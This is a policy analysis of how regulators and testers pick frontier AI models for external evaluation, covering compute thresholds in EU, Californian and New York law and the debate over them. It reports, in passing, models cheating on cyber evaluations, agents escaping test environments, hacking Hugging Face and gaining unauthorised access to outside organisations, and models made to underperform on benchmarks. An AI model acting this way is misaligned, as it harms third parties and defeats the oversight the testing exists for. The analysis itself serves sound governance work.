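# Rules for deciding which AI models receive external testing

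## What is a triage rule for AI testing, and why is one needed?

External testing of an AI model is evaluation for dangerous capabilities or behaviour by people independent of the company that developed it. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Testers want to know, for example, whether a model could break into a company's network on its own or help an amateur make a chemical weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards hold up against someone trying to get round them. A careful test takes weeks of skilled work, and developers release new models faster than the available testers can examine them. A triage rule sets which models testers examine, how deeply, and in what order, when they cannot examine all of them.

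### What a test involves

The simplest tests are sets of questions with automatic scoring. Harder tests run the model as an agent, a program that takes many steps by itself. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute has built simulated computer networks and measured how far various models get in attacking them. Other tests compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. The UK government's summary of two years of this work covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

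Much of the effort in testing goes into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. When a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, the tester learns very little about what it knows. For this reason, developers often give US government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

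Those US testers work at a small centre inside the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It and the UK Institute are the main government testers in this report. Non-profit organisations do similar work, such as METR, which studies how long and difficult a task AI systems can finish without help. Private contractors do a good part of the rest. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale, a commercial firm, published a chemistry benchmark in October 2026 through a partnership with the US centre, so a contractor may write a test and leave others to run it.

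The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has a detailed list of what evaluators need. It is part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route by which developers can comply with the EU AI Act. The list applies to a developer's own evaluation teams and to outside ones:

- People with a doctorate or equivalent research experience in the risk at hand, or with a recognised test of their own design, or with three years' work in the field.
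- Access that ordinary customers lack, such as the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the working it writes out before an answer) and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Enough computing power for long runs and for repeats, and engineers who can spot the software bug or the refusal that has dragged a score down.
- Time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The example is at least 20 business days, which the chapter treats as appropriate for most risks and most methods.

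A test with too small a computing budget can make a model look weaker than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the security firm Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) to see what recent models can do in cyber security. In later work, it raised the caps on agents' computing use and found that this changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to advance. Some tests also take a long time no matter how many people are available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described MirrorCode, a benchmark built with METR, in which models write code on their own for weeks at a stretch.

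Testers also have to check how a model got its score. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an unchecked score means little. The Institute has also disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed the security of its test environment. Competent testers now have to pay for containment as well.

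### Testers' time and the pace of releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how long each leading model stayed ahead on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, seventeen models took the lead, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. If testers received the median model on its release day and spent 20 business days, or four weeks, on it, they would finish more than halfway through its time in the lead.

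That is generous, because the 20 days most naturally apply to one risk at a time. The European Commission specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. One team assessing them in sequence would need sixteen weeks, and by then the lead would typically have changed hands twice. Finishing in four weeks would require four teams working in parallel.

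Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says that a stricter count would moderately lengthen several of the leads. However, leaders are a small part of the possible workload. The index covers 168 models released since January 2023, or about four a month. Testing each of them for 20 business days on each of the four risks would keep roughly fifteen teams continuously busy. This estimate is crude because it includes small models that nobody would want to test at length and leaves out updates, unreleased models and any models Epoch does not score.

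The UK AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff. Drawing fifteen teams from that group might look feasible on paper, but the same people also build the tests, research safeguards and brief policymakers. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the Institute had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models by December 2025. It began evaluating frontier systems in November 2023, so it has tested a little over one model a month. NIST reported that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The two figures can't be added together, because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and the two bodies examined some models jointly.

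The US centre also gets only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and it had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* earlier put the British body's funding at almost six times the US centre's and its staff at more than three times.

Governments could ease the problem by hiring more testers. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter wanted the safety unit of the EU's AI Office to grow to 100 staff, though they added that the market for such people is extremely tight. I doubt that more testers would remove the need for triage, because equal effort on every model would be a poor use of even a large staff. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano. They score about 150 and 141 on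 Epoch AI's index, a gap well outside the margin of error. A team with time to test only one of them has good reason to choose GPT-5.

### Triggers, misses and false alarms

Every triage rule needs a trigger, the measurable condition that sets off testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a current American example, an executive order from 2026. Its trigger is a model's score on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which national security agencies run. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers to hand it over for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. If those are calendar days, the maximum is about as long as the EU's 20 business days.

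Some legal triggers are presumptions, which hold until the developer produces evidence against them. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). The developer may contest this, but it bears the burden of proving that the model isn't dangerous.

Any trigger will sometimes miss a model that needed testing or raise a false alarm by selecting one that did not. For a given trigger, the only way to reduce misses is usually to lower the threshold, which produces more false alarms. The two errors also affect different people. False alarms take up weeks of testers' time and may delay a harmless product, while misses affect anyone the model goes on to harm.

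Misses are also much harder to count than false alarms. A false alarm leaves a report with few findings, but a miss leaves no record unless someone later tests the model or something bad happens. Secrecy makes misses even harder to count. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but has not published it. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch an error.

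### Whether, how deeply and when

A triage rule can settle how deeply a model is tested as well as whether it is tested at all. Depth may matter more when staff are short, since a two-day automated check and a two-month investigation can both be publicly reported as "testing". Under the Code of Practice, developers run light evaluations throughout a model's life and widen or deepen them if the results warrant it.

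When to test a model is a separate decision. Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix a problem or hold the model back. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and nobody can recall the copies. Testing after release doesn't give the developer that chance, but the deadline is softer, and testers need no permission to test open-weight models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two open models already in circulation, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber security as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing both before and after release.

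### Developers' own tests and outside tests

Many rules that look like triage for external testing actually govern a company's internal testing. Under the Code of Practice, for example, signatories must define trigger points for lighter evaluations. The European Commission suggests defining them by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power in use, or affordances (roughly, the tools and access that a model has). The developer runs these evaluations itself, can fully automate them, and need not meet the standards on staff and time set out above. A separate provision requires independent evaluators for the full assessment, with some exemptions.

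When a company promises to test a model again after a large increase in training compute, it has usually promised only internal testing. This is easy to mistake for a promise of external testing, because the two can have the same triggers and even use the same tests. Internal testing has advantages, since the developer's staff know the model best and can start during training. But their employer also wants to ship the product. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, worry that limits on acceptable risk may create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates, and the same worry applies to a test whose bad result would delay a launch.

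Unlike an internal rule, a rule for external testing depends on the developer giving outsiders access. Transformer notes that neither the British nor the American body has direct regulatory power. Where no law compels access, a model can meet the rule's criteria for testing and still be unavailable to testers.

### Four families of trigger

Ideally, a triage rule would select models by risk, meaning how likely a model is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Other industries do something similar. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still far too unreliable for such a rule to decide anything alone, so in practice triage rules rely on stand-ins for risk, which fall into four groups.

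- Training compute: the rule selects a model if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations.
- A judged jump in capability: the rule selects a model if its developer, or someone else, considers it far enough ahead of the last fully tested one.
- A capability screen: the rule selects a model if it does well enough on a short, mostly automated test.
- Reach: the rule selects a model if many people use it or if its developer distributes it widely.

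These criteria differ in how early they can be applied and how well they indicate risk. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but a capability screen needs a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and capabilities a better one. They would use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then judge those models' capabilities.

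## Which laws select models by training compute?

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models or companies have extra legal duties. Only the EU steers developers towards external testing, through a voluntary code that accompanies the law. California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage risk, but let them decide whether anyone outside the company tests their models.

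### The EU line at 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act has a separate class for the most capable general-purpose models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That definition is hard to apply, especially to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the Act also presumes, as section 1 mentioned, that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page). For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that peak, would reach this threshold in about 29 days.

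The presumption covers only general-purpose models. Under the working test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is not covered, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. The duties also apply to companies based outside Europe if they offer the model on the EU market.

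The threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, so a model can exceed the threshold and still be well behind the frontier. In a statement accompanying the Code of Practice's safety chapter, the experts who chaired its drafting wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, and cited estimates that the threshold would cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the Commission to use its existing tools, such as raising the threshold, offering a quick way to contest it, or using criteria based on capability.

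The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not reopen the Act itself. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended several parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, as the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

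A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will cross it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The two weeks can start before training does. Large training runs require months of planning and reserved computing power, so the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main run begins and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below, the developer keeps counting for the rest of the model's life, because later training may push the total over. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how the developer arrived at it.

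Notice this early leaves time, at least in principle, to find testers and agree terms of access.

The developer may attach arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises including details such as the architecture, number of parameters and training data. Officials also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold.

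The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a model safe. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. That seems right for choosing which models to test, because part of an evaluator's job is to find out whether the safeguards hold. A rule that exempted models for having safeguards would skip that check.

A developer must still meet its duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, so a developer with a weak model and a strong case may have to meet all the duties for a while. This falls short of the rapid mechanism the chairs had asked for.

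### Models below the line

The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, if its capabilities or impact match those of the top models. It can act on its own initiative or after its scientific panel issues a formal warning called a "qualified alert" (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include factors other than compute, such as the number of users, which a later section covers.

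If the Commission designates a model on these criteria, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to give the required notification, and may fine the company. Under Article 52, the Commission must publish and update a list of all the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

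The EU can use designation to cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but designation is not automatic. Someone has to notice the model, gather evidence about it and persuade the Commission, whereas the compute rule depends only on a calculation that the developer has to do anyway.

### What counts towards the total

Developers do not train a modern model in one run, so the total depends on what they include. The annex to the guidelines has a general rule, which is to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then works through cases. These count:

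- Pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), fine-tuning, and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters.
- Computation spent generating private synthetic data for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count.
- The training of any earlier model whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point.

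These do not:

- Synthetic data that is publicly accessible.
- Evaluations and red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses.
- Experiments that help only by teaching the staff something, such as research into more efficient training.
- The training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.
- The training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training.
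- Repeating a calculation to save memory.

Distillation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a company trains a large model, then uses it to write private training data for a small one. The compute used to write the data counts toward the small model's total, but the far greater compute used to train the large model does not. The small model may therefore gain considerable ability despite its low official total. The section on updates and distilled copies discusses this further.

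The estimate may also be off by 30% in either direction. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Developers can choose to estimate compute from how much work their chips did or from the model's design, and they must document their assumptions. An operation counts the same whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its reported total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

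The developer's own staff are the first to calculate a model's training compute. For models far above 10^25 FLOP, this hardly matters, because no plausible error would put them below the threshold. For models near the threshold, the choice of calculation method can decide whether the law selects them.

### From the line to an outside tester

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act gives the developer of a model in the class four main duties. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model and its hardware secure. The article does not specify who should do the evaluating. A recital, which explains the law without adding duties, allows for internal or independent external testing as appropriate. Under the Act's text alone, a company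 whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must test it but may do all the testing itself.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter commits companies that sign the chapter to having independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests, as part of the full risk assessment before release. This applies to each risk separately, so hiring a cybersecurity firm does not satisfy the commitment for biological weapons.

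Under the Code, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. It also needs expertise in the risk being tested and proper information security, and it must agree to protect the developer's secrets if it needs access to them. The developer must give the evaluator adequate access, information and time, to the standards described in section 1. The developer also may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs to the model, or the model's outputs, without their express permission, because it could use them to train its next model to pass the test.

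There are two exceptions. The first, covered in a later section, applies to a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. The second applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one.

### When no evaluator turns up

Under the Code, a signatory that can't appoint an external evaluator may go ahead without external testing if it started looking early and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The signatory must then treat the lack of outside evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

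Some such exception was probably unavoidable. Without it, a shortage of testers would put a company in breach through no fault of its own, or block the release of a model that might be harmless. In 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that the supply of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent, and it planned to take this into account in enforcement.

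The company controls most of the steps. It writes the call, sets the pay and confidentiality terms, judges whether applicants are qualified, and then decides how much the missing evidence should count. A call on unattractive terms may draw no applicants. The Code requires signatories to record key decisions and justify them if the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, asks. The AI Office could therefore examine a failed search, though probably after the model was on sale.

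The exception is also easiest to invoke when testers are busiest, and Appendix 3.5 does not direct available testers to the models that most need them. The EU's compute rule determines which models are eligible for outside testing but not the order in which they are tested, and each company searches for its own testers. A developer with a model just over 10^25 FLOP might book a biology team in March that a much more capable model needs in April, and both companies would have followed the Code.

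Timing should be less of a problem, because developers know that a large model is coming long before it exists and can search while it trains. If they waited until training ended, a search of 20 business days followed by a test of the same length would take eight weeks, slightly longer than the median leading model has stayed in the lead.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Appendix 3.5. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, PPC Land reported.

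A company that has not signed the Code still has the legal duties of Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about their activities. Signatories can expect oversight to focus on whether they follow the Code, and the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

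Nothing here requires a company that hasn't signed the Code to hire an independent evaluator. It could argue that its in-house testing is adequate, and the Commission would have to decide whether it was. The Code gives the Commission an obvious standard of comparison, and a company with no outside testing would have to justify its choice, but that is weaker than a rule requiring external testing.

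The Commission can also test models itself, and a company cannot lawfully refuse. The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes the power, which allows evaluations to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry them out. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July 2026:

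- The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, up to the full access that the company's own employees have.
- It can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did.
- When it judges an expert's independence, it looks at contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.
- In urgent cases it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

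This is the strongest right of access for outside testers in any of the laws compared here, and it depends on doubt about a particular model or company rather than on a compute threshold. It is unclear whether the Commission has the staff and equipment to use it. In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which drew on the German technology site Heise.

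### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

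The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the same month, on 24 August according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August according to Mondaq (*The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

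Arab48, by contrast, gives the impression that more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, answered questions about safety and security. Mondaq's breakdown is more specific and probably more accurate. If it is right, well under 30 companies had to account for their external testing, and the Commission has not named them.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, connected the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, traces the requests to incidents in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the requests concerned "security,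 external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The agents escaped during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

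The Commission's own guidelines give its position some support. Under them, a model's life begins with the main pre-training run, and developers should assess risk from then on. A model also counts as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it sells, or that affects people's rights in the EU. But the guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act, and the lawyers rely on the Act's own definition, which a court would have to weigh first. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would learn about a model through the compute threshold before training starts, but most of the duties that follow would not apply until the company decided to sell it.

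### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times the EU's. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or other major modification by the developer. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

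SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to do so. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses how involved outside evaluators were. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a company can comply by reporting truthfully that no outsider tested the model, though public embarrassment may push some companies towards it.

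New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect in January 2027. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

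| Law | Compute line | Revenue gate | Testing by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | 10^25 FLOP | None | Signatories commit to it, with two exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Company discloses how far outsiders took part |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Disclosure only |

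The revenue threshold exempts small firms and universities from the paperwork, but a company's sales are a poor guide to its model. Under the assumptions used earlier, training with 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A well-funded laboratory with no product on sale could afford that and stay below the revenue threshold.

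California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further than the state laws that passed by requiring developers above a similar compute threshold to hire an independent auditor every year. But an audit is different from external testing. An auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own written procedures, and can do so without testing a model, while an evaluator tests the model and may never look at the company's procedures. An audit might reveal that a company skipped its biology tests, but it would not by itself measure the model's biology capabilities.

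Two other California bills deal with certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as debated in 2025, would have let AI developers seek voluntary certification, for themselves or their models, from private bodies approved by the state. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill has a compute threshold or any other rule that selects models for testing. They might still help indirectly, because having more evaluators with recognised credentials would make it harder to use the EU's exception for failed searches for evaluators.

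### The federal government

The 10^26-operation threshold in the state laws comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies that trained models above that threshold to report their plans and the results of their own safety tests to the federal government. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2026 executive order described in section 1 has no compute threshold, and participation is voluntary, as it is under NIST's testing agreements.

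## How well does training compute indicate which models are dangerous?

Training compute is a fair guide to how capable a general-purpose model will be but a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Regulators use it largely because they can know it before the model exists. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether it is good enough for deciding which models to examine, and some of their claims can now be checked against later events.

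### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the most suitable measure for finding the general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Much of their case is practical. A developer can easily calculate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of training data. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold mostly exempts startups and universities.

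This protection for small developers weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, based on a rental price they call rather optimistic. The computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. If that continued, the same run would cost a little under $2 million in 2028.

A compute threshold is also harder to evade than a benchmark threshold without weakening the model. A developer who stays below it by training with less compute, using the same methods, gets a weaker model, which is less of a worry, whereas a developer can make a model score badly on a benchmark without making it any less capable.

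Scaling laws are evidence that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. These laws are relationships researchers have found between the compute used in training and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss that training can reduce by about the same proportion. Models with lower loss are usually better at useful tasks, and many of the skills involved, such as finding flaws in software, also help criminals.

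Heim and Koessler accept that each link from compute to loss to capability to risk is imperfect. Some skills have got worse as models grew, at least for a while, and others seem to appear suddenly. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a capable model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore want less reliable triggers to bring less burdensome requirements. A crude trigger can justify notifying a regulator and evaluating the model, but it should not generally determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they start a full ecological risk assessment.

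Koessler and colleagues say compute should not determine whether a risky activity, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, may go ahead. They would instead use capability thresholds to trigger extra safety measures.

When a compute threshold serves as the first filter, missing a dangerous model is more serious for testers than flagging a safe one, because models below the threshold never reach the later stages.

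### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that existing thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Part of the paper's evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years.

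These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they are based on the number of parameters rather than training compute. A developer can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on a great deal of text, so some of the small models that outperformed larger ones may have used a fair amount of compute. Still, Hooker gives good reasons to think that much of the improvement came from cleaner data and better training methods, which a compute threshold doesn't measure.

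Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict what a model will be able to do at a given scale. Scaling laws have reliably predicted only loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Performance on code generation has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have been much more erratic. If this pattern holds, compute may be a better guide to some dangers than to others. This unpredictability also means nobody can show that a particular dangerous ability appears at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and Hooker complains that no government has justified its choice of threshold.

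Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is very uncertain, but they offer a rationale that doesn't depend on knowing where danger begins. In mid-2024, training the most advanced models had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU threshold therefore covered models at the frontier, while the American threshold covered only models beyond it, with which nobody had any experience. Setting thresholds relative to the frontier is a sensible way to look for new dangers, but it justifies these particular numbers only until the frontier moves.

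Hooker pointed out in 2024 that no policy explained, for example, how to count the compute behind models that a developer averages together. The European Commission's guidelines now answer that and several similar questions, as section 2 described. Her point about whole systems is harder to answer. A developer can chain several modest models together, or give a model search tools and software to operate, and get a system that can do things none of the models could do alone. The training compute of any one model doesn't reflect these added capabilities.

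Hooker also objects that a compute threshold treats two models alike even if only one has had safety training. This objection matters little for deciding which models to test, because testers have to check the safeguards anyway (see section 2).

Training compute is probably least useful as an indicator of danger for specialised biology models. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the 10^23 threshold in President Biden's executive order by a factor of six, but Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than earlier models. She noted that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are also unsure about such thresholds, because specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, data quality matters much more, and few researchers have studied how these tools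 scale.

### Whether there is anything better

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay overlooks how compute thresholds can help select models for scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a cheap filter, regulators would have to order long and expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt startups more than the largest companies.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants no filter, but Hooker does want one. She would rank models on an index that combines several measures, with compute as at most one of them, and then examine the top 5 to 10%. Her proposal has a different weakness, which is that an index that includes benchmark scores requires someone to run the benchmarks on all the models first and to trust the results. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a test that takes little effort to run can be reliable, which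 a later section discusses.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Shortly after California's governor questioned compute thresholds in 2024, Transformer's article predicted that new dangerous capabilities would appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. This prediction can now be checked. As an example of a good threshold, the article suggested one above the compute used for GPT-4 and below what OpenAI was expected to use for GPT-5.

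Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT generation before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the previous one, and that GPT-5's pre-training alone would have taken about 10^27 operations had the pattern continued. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI cautions that the exact figures are uncertain.

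Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is one analyst's view, but it fits OpenAI's next decision.

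The scaling laws may still have held. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimated the relationship between compute and benchmark scores from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, then extrapolated from it. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, matched or slightly exceeded the prediction. The estimate is informal and uses one company's models. If it is right, extra pre-training still improved ability, but developers had found ways to improve it with less compute.

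If GPT-4.5 and the newer flagship are both well above a compute threshold, the threshold selects both, and it doesn't matter which used more. But if testers are short of time and rank models by compute, they will examine GPT-4.5 before the newer flagship. The episode is therefore much stronger evidence against using compute to rank models than against using it to select them.

Which compute a rule counts also matters. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, with one exception in robotics, no more than about 14%. That advice looks dated now that developers use substantial compute for reinforcement learning. EU and Californian rules also count later training by the developer. But GPT-5 would still rank below GPT-4.5 under those rules, because Epoch AI's comparison already covers all training compute. Epoch AI expected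 this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use at least as much compute as GPT-4.5.

### Computing time spent when a model is used

A developer or user can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute on each question. For example, the model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best. This compute does not count towards the training total.

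Hooker cites research finding that improvements made after pre-training, including better prompting and tools, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and concludes that a threshold based on training compute misses large changes in risk. Heim and Koessler cite the same research but argue that a regulator can allow for these improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower than it otherwise would. They doubt that such improvements will let a model match one that had orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models.

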